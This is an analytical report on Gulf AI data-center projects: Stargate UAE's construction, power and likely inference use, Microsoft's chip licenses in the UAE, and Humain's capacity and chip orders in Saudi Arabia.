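The last case is unlikely, because Khazna has shown that it can put up two buildings at once and has good reason to overlap the phases. But the "next phase" may cover only another 200 MW, in which case even January 2029 would be too early for the whole cluster. Work could also have started after the last satellite image, which would make these dates too late. A new image would resolve much of this uncertainty.

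G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to complete the 1 GW in three years, or around October 2028, which is close to the best case in the revised calculation. The forecast was loose, and Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, which covered the same construction update, reported that the full timeline was still unconfirmed.

An electricity forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie points to slower growth. In March 2026, the firm estimated that data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, according to Hundt and colleagues. The extra 3 TWh a year averages about 340 MW. Data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so the forecast allows for about 430 to 570 MW of new data centers in the entire country, including Microsoft's and the one in Ajman. A full Stargate UAE alone would use 5 to 7 TWh a year at the same utilization.

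Wood Mackenzie therefore either expected much less than 1 GW at the campus by 2030 or expected the chips to sit idle much of the time. Hundt and colleagues, lawyers at King & Spalding, add that data centers could take a far larger share of demand under more optimistic scenarios. Still, the forecast is a reason not to assume that the whole energy industry is planning around January 2028.

The finished cluster's computing capacity is less certain than its electrical capacity, because over a third of Epoch AI's projected 2 million H100-equivalents depends on the later buildings getting newer, more efficient chips than the first two.

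### Spreading out the remaining capacity

The original plan put the campus on a single site of 10 square miles. The six people who spoke to Reuters in September 2026 said officials began to reconsider this soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map purporting to show its location.

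An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans expected the first phase to go ahead in Abu Dhabi, with changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters uses "first phase" to mean the entire 1 GW Stargate UAE. The Straits Times reported that the rest, up to 4 GW, would probably go to several locations. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, far from the present site.

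G42 replied that work is progressing as planned and that the project's specifics are "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is mostly consistent with Reuters' account, because a review could change where the later buildings go while Khazna continues with the first ones on schedule.

None of the sources described a total below 5 GW. Reuters couldn't determine how close officials were to a new master plan, or how it would affect cost and timing. Each additional site would need its own grid connection, cooling and security, and underground halls take longer to build than steel sheds on flat desert. But crews could work at several sites at once, and no single substation would have to carry 5 GW. The new plan could speed up or slow construction, but it would almost certainly cost more.

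The plan changes little before 2028. The two finished buildings will stay where they are, and apparently so will the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE. Protecting that 800 MW is the most likely cause of near-term delay, because blast-resistant concrete and extra backup cooling, two of the measures under discussion, have to be designed in before construction. If engineers were still redesigning in the autumn of 2026, that could explain why mobilization started only in December, but no source makes this connection.

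The other 4 GW had no timetable. In October 2025 G42's acting chief global affairs officer, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company was in "deep discussions" about that capacity with other American hyperscalers, according to Maccioni. None of them has since announced a contract for any of it. Beyond the first gigawatt, G42 has land and a political agreement, but the buildings may now go elsewhere.

### Electricity for the campus

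Commerce's announcement lists nuclear, solar and gas power for the completed campus, but not the amount of each. In Abu Dhabi one state company, EWEC, buys all the electricity from power stations and supplies it to the distribution companies. The campus can therefore run without its own power station if the grid has enough total capacity and a strong enough connection to the site.

The first two buildings are easy to supply with electricity. Even if the 200 MW covers only IT equipment, and cooling and losses add 40%, they would need 280 MW. The UAE used 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of almost 20 GW, so the two buildings would add about 1.4% to demand.

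For the next 800 MW, Abu Dhabi is building two large power plants that it has linked to AI. One is a solar farm with batteries, developed by EWEC and the state clean-energy company Masdar. It has 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage, and its developers expect it to deliver 1 GW day and night once it opens in 2027. *Mega clean energy projects to boost AI and data centre growth* (Cabral, 2025) puts the cost at $6 billion.

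The arithmetic is plausible. Supplying a steady gigawatt takes 24 GWh a day, which the panels can generate in the equivalent of about 4.6 hours of full sun. Full batteries can supply 1 GW for 19 hours, longer than a winter night. Several dusty or cloudy days in a row would drain them, so the system needs a backup.

The backup is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, owned by the Abu Dhabi energy company TAQA. It is an open-cycle plant, in which the hot exhaust escapes instead of driving a second turbine. Such plants are quick to build and start, but they waste fuel and usually run only during short peaks in demand, according to The National's *Taqa and Ewec to develop 1GW gas turbine plant in Abu Dhabi* (2025). TAQA nevertheless promises "flexible baseload power" from it. The plant has about 3.6 billion dirhams (roughly $1 billion) in financing and was under construction when the financing closed,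 according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*.

TAQA and EWEC say that the gas plant will power "data centre projects", without naming the campus. If Stargate UAE's 1 GW is IT power, the site needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW from the grid. The gas and solar plants could together supply that, and the solar plant alone could supply most of it. But the two plants don't provide 2 GW of constant supply, because the gas plant is partly a backup for the solar plant. If both open roughly on time, electricity probably won't delay the first gigawatt.

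The full 5 GW would be much harder to power. Running continuously, it would use 44 TWh a year, the quarter of national demand that Zanon describes. If the 5 GW counts only IT power, the share rises to 30–35%. In late May 2025, less than two weeks after the two presidents unveiled the campus, the UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, called the growth in power demand "overwhelming", even "for a country like us". Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025) reports that he blamed data centers in part, along with too little investment in energy production.

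The largest new source of supply after the two plants is Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas plant in Abu Dhabi. Its owners completed the $2.1 billion financing in November 2026, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026), and it is due to start commercial operation in 2029, according to Zawya's *TAQA-led consortium awarded 2.6GW Taweelah C IPP in Abu Dhabi*. It will supply the general grid, so data centers will compete with homes, factories and air conditioners for its output. Abu Dhabi expects its installed capacity to reach 50 GW by 2050, according to Rahman's *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). A 5 GW campus would fit into a system of that size, but it would be very difficult to fit into the 2029 grid.

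### What the partners want it for

Commerce describes the campus as a regional platform from which American hyperscalers could offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would run the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region, according to WAM's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Commerce also says the computing resources are "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The approved providers presumably include Core42, G42's cloud arm.

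Distance to users matters only for inference. Light in an optical fiber travels 3,200 km in about 16 milliseconds, so a model in Abu Dhabi can answer someone in Mumbai or Cairo with little delay.

The population figure looks too high. A circle of that radius includes Pakistan, Iran, Turkey, Egypt, Ethiopia and most of India, but leaves out Bangladesh, Indonesia, nearly all of China and most of Europe. By a rough count, about 2.5 billion people live inside it, which is closer to a third of the world than to half. That is still a huge market, though many of them are poor and may not pay for much AI.

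OpenAI's stated plans are also mostly for inference. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes using OpenAI's tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation, and providing nationwide access to ChatGPT. The six partners promised "nation-scale compute, and low latency inferencing" in their joint release, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. Larry Ellison of Oracle said the completed 1 GW could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

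The UAE could hardly use a full gigawatt domestically, however. It has about 11 million people, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI ran its entire worldwide business, including training, on 1.9 GW. The UAE government plans to use far more AI than most governments. In April 2026 it set a goal of applying AI agents, which use much more compute than chatbots, in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. Even so, most of Stargate UAE's capacity will have to go to customers abroad or some other large use.

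G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants those customers. In October 2026 he said that AI services could become an export industry for the UAE and that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* notes that this figure is a potential reach with no published method, and that G42 named no overseas customers and gave no forecast of export revenue in its announcement. Four billion is about half the world's population, so the number may be Commerce's figure again.

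The share of the 1 GW that OpenAI has contracted to use is not public. OpenAI's announcement gives the size of the cluster and the 200 MW due in 2026, but not how much the company has reserved. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of the whole site and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. According to Developing Telecoms, Bloomberg reported before the launch that OpenAI would be "one of the primary anchor tenants", which allows for others. OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes them as covering energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI, and does not mention data-center capacity.

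If OpenAI has committed to the full gigawatt for ten years, it will have to find work for that capacity, which could include training. If it has reserved only enough to serve the UAE and its neighbors, G42 must find other tenants before it is worth building the remaining 800 MW. The partners' announcements are consistent with either arrangement.

None of these statements mentions training as a use of the campus. The closest is a line in OpenAI's announcement about Stargate's aim of building "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". OpenAI trains models at Stargate sites in the United States, so the phrase could include training, but it describes the worldwide program and does not commit the company to anything in Abu Dhabi. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the project the first Stargate outside the United States and a milestone in OpenAI's work with other governments,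 according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

Khazna designed the liquid cooling at its Ajman data center for "large-scale AI training and inference applications", according to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*. This describes what the building can handle, not what a customer has agreed to do there, and a company trying to rent out space has an incentive to advertise both uses.

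The partners' silence about training is only modest evidence that they plan mainly for inference, because they had reasons not to mention training. In May 2025 they needed approval from US officials who were already nervous about sending chips to the Gulf, and regional cloud services were much easier to defend than building the next frontier model there. The hardware doesn't show which use they plan, since the same GB300s can train a model one month and serve it the next. American officials may eventually know how the chips are used, because the monitoring system that G42 is piloting will track every workload on its clusters, according to the UAE Embassy. Neither government has promised to publish the results.

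## Microsoft's AI chips in the UAE

Microsoft was already running AI chips in the UAE when the Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025. Microsoft has said what it uses its chips there for, while the partners in Stargate UAE have only described plans.

Microsoft reported two batches of chips in an account published that month. Under licenses from the Biden administration, it had accumulated A100s, H100s and H200s equivalent to 21,500 A100s (Nvidia's generation before the H100). ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE, secures US export licenses* dates those licenses to 2024. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft would ship as GB300s.

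Microsoft attributes its early start to the work it did to meet the licenses' security conditions. It had also bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024 and signed a binding agreement with the company on physical security, export controls and customer checks. Its cloud service, Azure, has run a group of data centers in Dubai since 2019, according to ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026), so the first batch of chips didn't have to wait for a new campus.

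### From A100-equivalents to GB300s

An A100-equivalent is a unit like the H100-equivalent, but based on the older A100 chip. Microsoft doesn't explain in its account how it converted between chips, but Nvidia's specifications allow a good estimate.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 2.5 |

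The first figure comes from Nvidia's A100 datasheet and the last from Nvidia's comparison of its chip generations. The Nvidia datasheet for the H100 gives 3,958, but a footnote explains that this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and that the ordinary speed is half as high. The table uses ordinary speeds throughout. For the September 2025 licenses:

- 60,400 × 624 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 7,500 GB300s
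- 7,500 × 2.5 ≈ 19,000 H100-equivalents
- 7,500 ÷ 72 per rack × 140 kW per rack ≈ 15,000 kW, or 15 MW

The 8-bit comparison depends on which number format is used. The A100 does its 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers, while newer chips have a fast 8-bit format for fractional numbers, which AI models mostly use. Nvidia has since cut back the whole-number hardware. A GB300 rack performs only 24,000 trillion whole-number operations a second, or about 330 trillion per chip, according to Nvidia's specifications. On that measure a GB300 is slower than an A100, and Microsoft's licenses would cover more than 110,000 GB300s, which can't be the intended meaning. The sensible comparison, used in the table, is between each chip's fastest 8-bit format. Comparing the chips on 16-bit numbers, which are also common in training, gives the same ratio of eight A100s to one GB300.

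The estimated number of chips depends on how a GB300 is compared with an A100. On 4-bit numbers, a GB300 is twelve times as fast, which would reduce the shipment to about 5,000 chips. This may matter legally because the US export rules use total processing performance, on which an A100 scores about 5,000 at either 8 or 4 bits, while a GB300 scores 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. If the licenses used the higher score, Microsoft could import only about 5,000 chips. By memory, a GB300 equals 3.6 of the larger A100s, which would make the shipment almost 17,000 chips. The best estimate is still 7,500, since "equivalent" normally refers to computing speed.

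Some news reports dropped the word "equivalent". An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) said that the licenses let Microsoft ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", including GB300s. Anyone who read that as a count of GB300s would have overestimated the shipment about eightfold. They would also have thought Microsoft's allowance was nearly twice G42's 35,000, when G42's was more than four times Microsoft's. Racks for 60,000 actual GB300s would need almost 120 MW, more than the largest training run in Epoch AI's database drew, so a reader could mistake a modest cloud deployment for a site that could train a frontier model.

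Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) correctly counted the chips in A100 equivalents. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also gave a correct total, over 80,000 A100-class chips, but it listed only A100s, H100s and H200s, omitting the GB300s that account for about three-quarters of that total.

The first batch's 21,500 A100-equivalents equal about 6,800 H100-equivalents. The batch could contain anywhere from 6,800 chips, if nearly all are H100s and H200s (which have the same peak speed), to 21,500, if nearly all are A100s.

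### What Microsoft uses the chips for

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its UAE chips to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. The chips also support applications such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and services that Microsoft and G42 provide together to companies, public bodies and consumers.

This is inference, because Microsoft only runs models that their developers have already trained. Taken literally, Microsoft's statement also means that copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were in the UAE by late 2025. The company may have sent some requests to data centers abroad, though, and its account isn't detailed enough to show whether it did.

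The statement can only describe the first batch, because Microsoft had not yet shipped the GB300s. But the Abu Dhabi Media Office said the full 80,000 A100-equivalents would power Azure's AI services, so Microsoft seems to plan a similar use for the second batch.

Local demand makes this plausible. Microsoft estimates that 59.4% of people in the UAE use generative AI, the highest share in the world, ahead of Singapore's 58.6%. That would be about 6.5 million people. The company says it is having trouble keeping up with demand in the country and isn't building too far ahead of it. Cloud companies have good reason to tell investors this, but if it's true, moving any chips to training would leave paying customers waiting.

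The chips would also be a poor choice for pre-training a frontier model. The two batches total about 26,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what the first two Abu Dhabi buildings should hold, and Microsoft describes the chips as spread across data centers around the country.

Smaller kinds of training are possible. A bank could fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the bank's own documents to better handle their vocabulary and formats. This counts as training because it changes the weights, but it may need only a few chips for a few hours. Microsoft could also use spare chips to generate the attempts at tasks that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Microsoft mentions neither use in its account, and outsiders would not be able to see either one.

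Researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi specialize in large models and post-training, the stages that follow pre-training, and have worked with others to train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The lab's partners receive grants of computing time on Azure. Microsoft doesn't say where the models were trained, and Azure customers can use chips in many countries. These are humanitarian projects for languages with little written text to learn from, so they probably needed very little compute by frontier standards.

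Gulf News' *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth* says that the systems will support "large-scale model training", a claim that doesn't appear in Microsoft's own account. The phrase may come from a briefing or be the newspaper's own interpretation, and it is weak evidence without a named model or customer. The license terms might show what Microsoft is allowed to do with the chips, but the company has described them only as "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

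### Expansion since November 2025

Two days after publishing its chip figures, Microsoft announced a much larger project with G42. The companies would add 200 MW of data-center capacity through Khazna, which they expected to "start coming online before the end of 2026", according to their joint release, carried by Zawya. A single working hall would meet that expectation, so very little of the capacity may be available in 2026.

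If Microsoft filled all 200 MW with GB300s, it would need 64,000 to 100,000 of them. The September 2025 licenses would cover about a tenth of that. Either Microsoft wanted much of the space for ordinary cloud servers, or it expected permission to import more AI chips. It got that permission in July 2026, when the new export rule exempted it from license requirements for the UAE.

Microsoft's budget is large enough to fill the space with AI chips, at least over several years. The company plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029. About a third of that is the G42 stake and operating costs, and the rest is capital spending on data centers: $4.6 billion by the end of 2025 and $5.5 billion from 2026 to 2029. At Epoch AI's typical cost, servers and networking for 200 MW of AI computing would cost $5.2 billion. That estimate leaves out the buildings, which Khazna is supplying. It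 is close to the $5.5 billion, but this may be a coincidence, because the $5.5 billion also has to cover ordinary cloud equipment. The 7,500 GB300s that Microsoft already had licenses for would cost only about $375 million.

In September 2026, seven months into the war with Iran, Microsoft raised its planned spending in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait to more than $10 billion by 2030. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company was keeping all its prewar investments and adding to them, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Smith declined to break the total down by country or project, partly for security reasons.

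Microsoft had already announced $7.9 billion of the $10 billion as capital and operating spending in the UAE for 2026 to 2029, according to TMTPost's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*. That leaves a little over $2 billion in new money for all four countries. Even if all of it went to AI data centers, it would pay for only about 55 MW at Epoch AI's rate, and some will probably go to the cloud regions Microsoft is preparing in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

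Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on subsea and overland cables across the Middle East. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) describes the cables as backup connections. They matter mainly for inference, since a training run at a single site could continue without them.

It is unclear whether any of the 200 MW has opened. Khazna's December 2026 announcement also covered 200 MW, but in the first two buildings of the UAE–US AI Campus, which are meant for OpenAI. Telecompaper's summary doesn't mention Microsoft. Nagraj reported that Khazna was about to deliver a 100 MW data center in Ajman. This could provide half of Microsoft's expansion, since the builder and timing match, but that is only a guess.

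| Microsoft capacity in the UAE | H100-equivalents | Latest status reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under the Biden-era licenses | 6,800 | In use, November 2025 |
| GB300s licensed in September 2025 | 19,000 | Not yet shipped, November 2025 |
| 200 MW with Khazna, if filled with GB300s | 160,000–250,000 | Due to start opening by the end of 2026 |

The rows may overlap, because Microsoft could put the licensed GB300s in Khazna's new buildings. It has some reason to do so, since GB300 racks are entirely liquid-cooled and data centers built for ordinary cloud servers usually need refitting before they can house them.

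Only the first row is confirmed as operating, and it is less than half a percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The capacity operating in December 2026 is probably higher, because the licensed GB300s would fill only about 105 racks and Microsoft has had more than a year to ship and install them. The shipment that reached the UAE in May 2026 may have included some of these chips. If all the licensed chips are running, Microsoft has about 26,000 H100-equivalents in the country, plus whatever it has imported since July under the exemption.

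## Humain's own data centers and cloud in Saudi Arabia

Humain plans far more computing capacity in Saudi Arabia than Microsoft has in the UAE, but its only working cluster of publicly known size is much smaller than Microsoft's. Humain's Nvidia-based cloud had 1.1 MW of capacity in September 2026, according to Ismail (2026). The company's lowest target for 2030 is more than 1,700 times that.

### The targets

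In August 2025 Humain planned to build 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034, according to Semafor, which interviewed Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin. A year later Middle East AI News put the 2034 figure at 6.6 GW. *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) quotes Amin as saying Humain had declared "a build towards 3 gigawatts", without a date. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 2030 as the date.

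It is unclear whether Humain has raised its 2030 data-center target from 1.9 to 3 GW. When Martin asked Amin about increasing the target, Amin said he could build faster but was matching the pace of construction to sales. Two days later, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) still gave the target as 1.9 GW. The 3 GW figure may include data centers that Humain builds for tenants such as xAI, but that is a guess.

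Even 1.9 GW would be about four times the capacity of all Saudi data centers in early 2026. Those data centers, including the ones for ordinary servers, had 467 MW, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Starting from almost nothing, Humain would have to add about 475 MW a year until the end of 2030, which is more each year than the whole country added in total between 2021 and early 2026.

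Most of the long-term plan depends on one site. MEED Projects' *Humain* describes a 6 GW campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh, with six plots of 1 GW each and a budget of about $48 billion. MEED Projects listed progress as zero in May 2026. In September Humain chose a contractor for the campus's infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The arrangement is "early contractor involvement", which usually means the contractor helps with the design before the two sides agree on a final price.

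MEED Projects gives November 2029 as the campus's completion date, about five years before Humain's 2034 target date for 6 GW. The 2029 date probably applies to the roads and utilities, not to 6 GW of finished data halls. The campus is about as large as the entire 2034 target, so Humain probably plans to meet most of that target there, and adding the two figures would count the same gigawatts twice.

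### What is running

The Nvidia cloud uses HGX B300 systems, which have the same generation of chip as the GB300 but come as separate servers instead of 72-chip racks. Humain hasn't given a chip count for the 1.1 MW. A later order for the same systems, about 6,000 chips in 14 MW, allows an estimate:

- 14,000 kW ÷ 6,000 chips ≈ 2.3 kW per chip
- 1,100 kW ÷ 2.3 kW per chip ≈ 470 chips
- 470 chips × 2.5 ≈ 1,200 H100-equivalents

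A cluster of 470 chips can serve a ministry or fine-tune a model, but it is far too small to train a frontier model. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings should hold about 200 times as much computing capacity.

Humain also has AMD chips. AMD (2026) announced on August 31 that its MI355X systems were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". AMD calls this a production deployment but doesn't give the number of chips or megawatts, so it could be a few racks or several thousand chips.

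The oldest of the three clusters, in Dammam on the Gulf coast, uses inference chips designed by the American company Groq. In August 2025, Humain and Groq called it the world's largest AI inference hub, with users in more than 130 countries, Semafor reported. Humain had not then disclosed the capacity of its existing data centers. Its announcements in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about Nvidia and AMD, and it is unclear whether the Groq cluster has grown.

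These gaps make Humain's total capacity impossible to calculate, but it is probably far below the targets. Even if the AMD and Groq clusters were each ten times the size of the Nvidia cloud, Humain would be running about 23 MW, or a little over 1% of the 1.9 GW target.

### The two sites due in spring 2026

Humain had promised much more by now. In August 2025, Amin said the company had broken ground on data centers in Riyadh and Dammam. Both were to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). That month, he also told Semafor that Humain had secured electricity for one 100 MW data center due in 2026 and was still discussing power for its wider plans with the energy minister and utilities.

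Neither the Riyadh nor the Dammam opening seems to have been announced. Baxtel's *Humain*, a directory entry for the Riyadh site, lists it as under construction, as does Baxtel's entry for Dammam, but both are undated and may be old. Humain's cloud launch, at the country's main technology conference two months after the deadline, is better evidence that the sites had not opened. The figure given there was 1.1 MW, and Humain would surely have mentioned 200 MW of new data centers if it had them.

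Even if the buildings had been ready, Humain would have had trouble getting chips for them. It got its first announced US export approval only in November 2025, and the 6,000-chip order was due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. The sites therefore almost certainly did not open on schedule at anything near full capacity. One of them might have a small working hall, since "up to 100 MW" sets no minimum.

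In October 2026 Humain was seeking a builder for a 100 MW data center at Al-Saad, with an option to expand it to 200 MW, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Despite the headline, this is probably not the late Riyadh site, because Humain announced the Al-Saad campus in December 2025, months after it said it had broken ground in Riyadh. If they are the same project, Humain has effectively restarted it. It would then open in mid-2028 at the earliest, two years late, assuming construction takes the 18 months Khazna needed for each of its first Abu Dhabi buildings.

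### The next steps, without double counting

An announced chip order and an announced data center often represent the same megawatts, because the chips will be installed in that data center. The safest way to total Humain's plans is to add up the chips and not count the construction projects separately.

The nearest deliveries are from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides the October 2026 plan into three parts:

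- 14 MW of HGX B300 systems, about 6,000 GPUs, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026
- 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation, for an unnamed American customer by June 2027
- 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for Humain's own cloud by July or August 2027

The last two, with about 21,000 GPUs between them, still depended on final agreements. Humain had earlier said its Nvidia cloud would grow to about 35 MW by mid-2027. The 1.1 MW already running, the 14 MW and the 20 MW add up to 35.1 MW, so the cloud's expansion is almost certainly part of the 84 MW.

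The order probably exceeds Humain's export approval, which covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, because most of the GPUs in the order are much faster than a GB300. Epoch AI projects 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the later Abu Dhabi buildings. At that rate, 70 MW of Vera Rubin systems would provide 110,000 to 154,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the 70 MW includes cooling. With the B300s, the whole order is equivalent to 50,000 to 68,000 GB300s. Humain or its American customer will probably need another license before the 2027 deliveries.

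Nvidia's larger plans are less definite. In May 2025 it announced up to 500 MW in Saudi Arabia over five years, beginning with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. By November 2025, the plan was for Humain to deploy 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Humain hasn't published how many will go to each country. If the Saudi part is still 500 MW, that would be enough power for 160,000 to 260,000 GB300s, which leaves more than half of the 600,000 for the United States.

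The 84 MW order would bring 27,000 GPUs to Saudi Arabia by August 2027, or 4.5% of the 600,000, more than halfway through those three years. Nothing in the order is recognizable as the 18,000-GPU supercomputer. Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier Nvidia targets, but it has delivered so little of the original plan that treating the order as extra capacity would be generous.

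AMD's schedule starts slightly later. AMD, Humain and the networking company Cisco plan up to 250 MW of AMD's MI400 chips, with the first capacity coming online in the second half of 2027. This is the next phase of a joint venture that aims for up to 1 GW by 2030, including the 250 MW. The 1 GW probably also includes an earlier $10 billion deal for 500 MW of AMD chips within five years, which Fortune (2025) reported, but the companies haven't confirmed that it does.

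Two other announcements also involve 250 MW. In January 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund offered up to $1.2 billion toward 250 MW of Humain data centers. In August Humain expanded a design-and-build contract with Al-Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor, from 50 to 250 MW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). AMD's announcement came five days after Al-Moammar's. The three announcements could cover the financing, construction and chips for one project, but no source connects them. The chip total below includes the 250 MW only once.

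Humain's remaining order is with Qualcomm, another American chip designer. In October 2025, Qualcomm said Humain would install 200 MW of the company's chips by 2026, mainly for inference, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). It is unclear whether any have arrived.

| Chip plan | Capacity (MW) | Timing | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | 1 | Running in September 2026 | None |
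| Nvidia order of October 2026 | 84 | Late 2026 to August 2027 | Growth of the Nvidia cloud to 35 MW |
| Rest of Nvidia's 500 MW | 415 | By 2030 | Possibly chips for xAI |
| AMD–Cisco, next phase | 250 | From the second half of 2027 | Possibly the Al-Moammar buildings |
| AMD–Cisco, remainder | 750 | By 2030 | AMD's earlier 500 MW deal |
| Qualcomm | 200 | Originally 2026 | None known |
| Total | 1,700 | | |

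The total is close to the 1.9 GW target but little more than half of 3 GW. Nearly all of it comes from "up to" figures, which are maximums, and only the capacity in the first row is confirmed to be running. If the Nvidia deliveries arrive on time and AMD's first systems follow, Humain might have 100 to 200 MW of new capacity at the end of 2027. It would then need to add close to 600 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW three years later.

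Plans like these can shrink, as they did at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. In February 2025 DataVolt and Neom, the state development that includes Oxagon, agreed on a 1.5 GW first phase to be operational by 2028, according to MEED. The current plan for 2028 is 100 MW, as part of a 360 MW phase. The original 1.5 GW was never fully funded. The agreement came with an investment of about $5 billion, or $3.3 million per megawatt, less than a third of what data-center buildings usually cost.

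### Who uses the capacity

The best-documented Saudi customer is the Ministry of Commerce. Ismail reports that it uses the Nvidia cloud for regulatory inspections, fraud detection and business registration. These uses are mostly inference, perhaps with some fine-tuning on government records. Humain says that the cluster's utilization is above 90%, which Middle East AI News treats as confirmation that demand exceeds supply.

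The 90 percent utilization figure is weak evidence for demand on the scale Humain plans. Ninety percent of 470 chips is about 420, which a ministry and a few large companies could easily take up. The published figure also comes without a definition of "utilization", which could mean either that customers have reserved the chips or that the chips are busy.

Amin told Martin more broadly, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed." He said much the same in August 2025 about both existing data centers and those under construction. This is believable, but it is partly a result of how Humain finances its data centers. Lenders ask who will rent a data center before they finance it, so Amin builds at the pace he finds customers. A company that does this will always have sold most of its capacity in advance, whether it is building 10 MW or 1 GW.

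The claim also doesn't fit every project. Humain and DataVolt had already started building at Oxagon when the site's first customer signed in October 2026. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI chips, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Such agreements usually aren't binding. Nebius would take up to half of the first 100 MW, or 14% of the 360 MW phase. The site is due to open in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027.

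Humain may fund some of the demand for its own data centers. Amin says Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom. Soliman, the analyst who discussed Nvidia's Gulf orders, told Hancock that this is "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". If Humain invests in a startup that then rents Humain's chips, the sale is real but is weaker evidence of market demand than a sale to an independent customer.

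In August 2025 Amin said that only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor. Humain can serve customers abroad by selling inference on its Groq cluster in Dammam. A programmer in Brazil or India can send a question to a model there over the internet and pay for the answer, without signing a lease or permanently moving any data.

The 1% is a share of customers, not of computing or revenue, so thousands of foreign programmers who each try a model for a few minutes might use less compute than a single Saudi bank. The figure is more than a year old and predates the Nvidia cloud, which Humain sells to Saudi ministries and companies. The domestic share has probably risen since. But Nebius and the unnamed American customer would together take 100 MW, several times what Humain plans for its own Nvidia cloud.

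Humain's business plan also favors inference. Amin told Martin that the company was expanding its sales of access to AI models through a marketplace, while also building data centers for hyperscalers that buy their own chips. He wants Humain to be a "Switzerland" for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Humain can sell inference on these models even if OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading American developers never send theirs to Saudi Arabia. One of its platforms is built on M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites.

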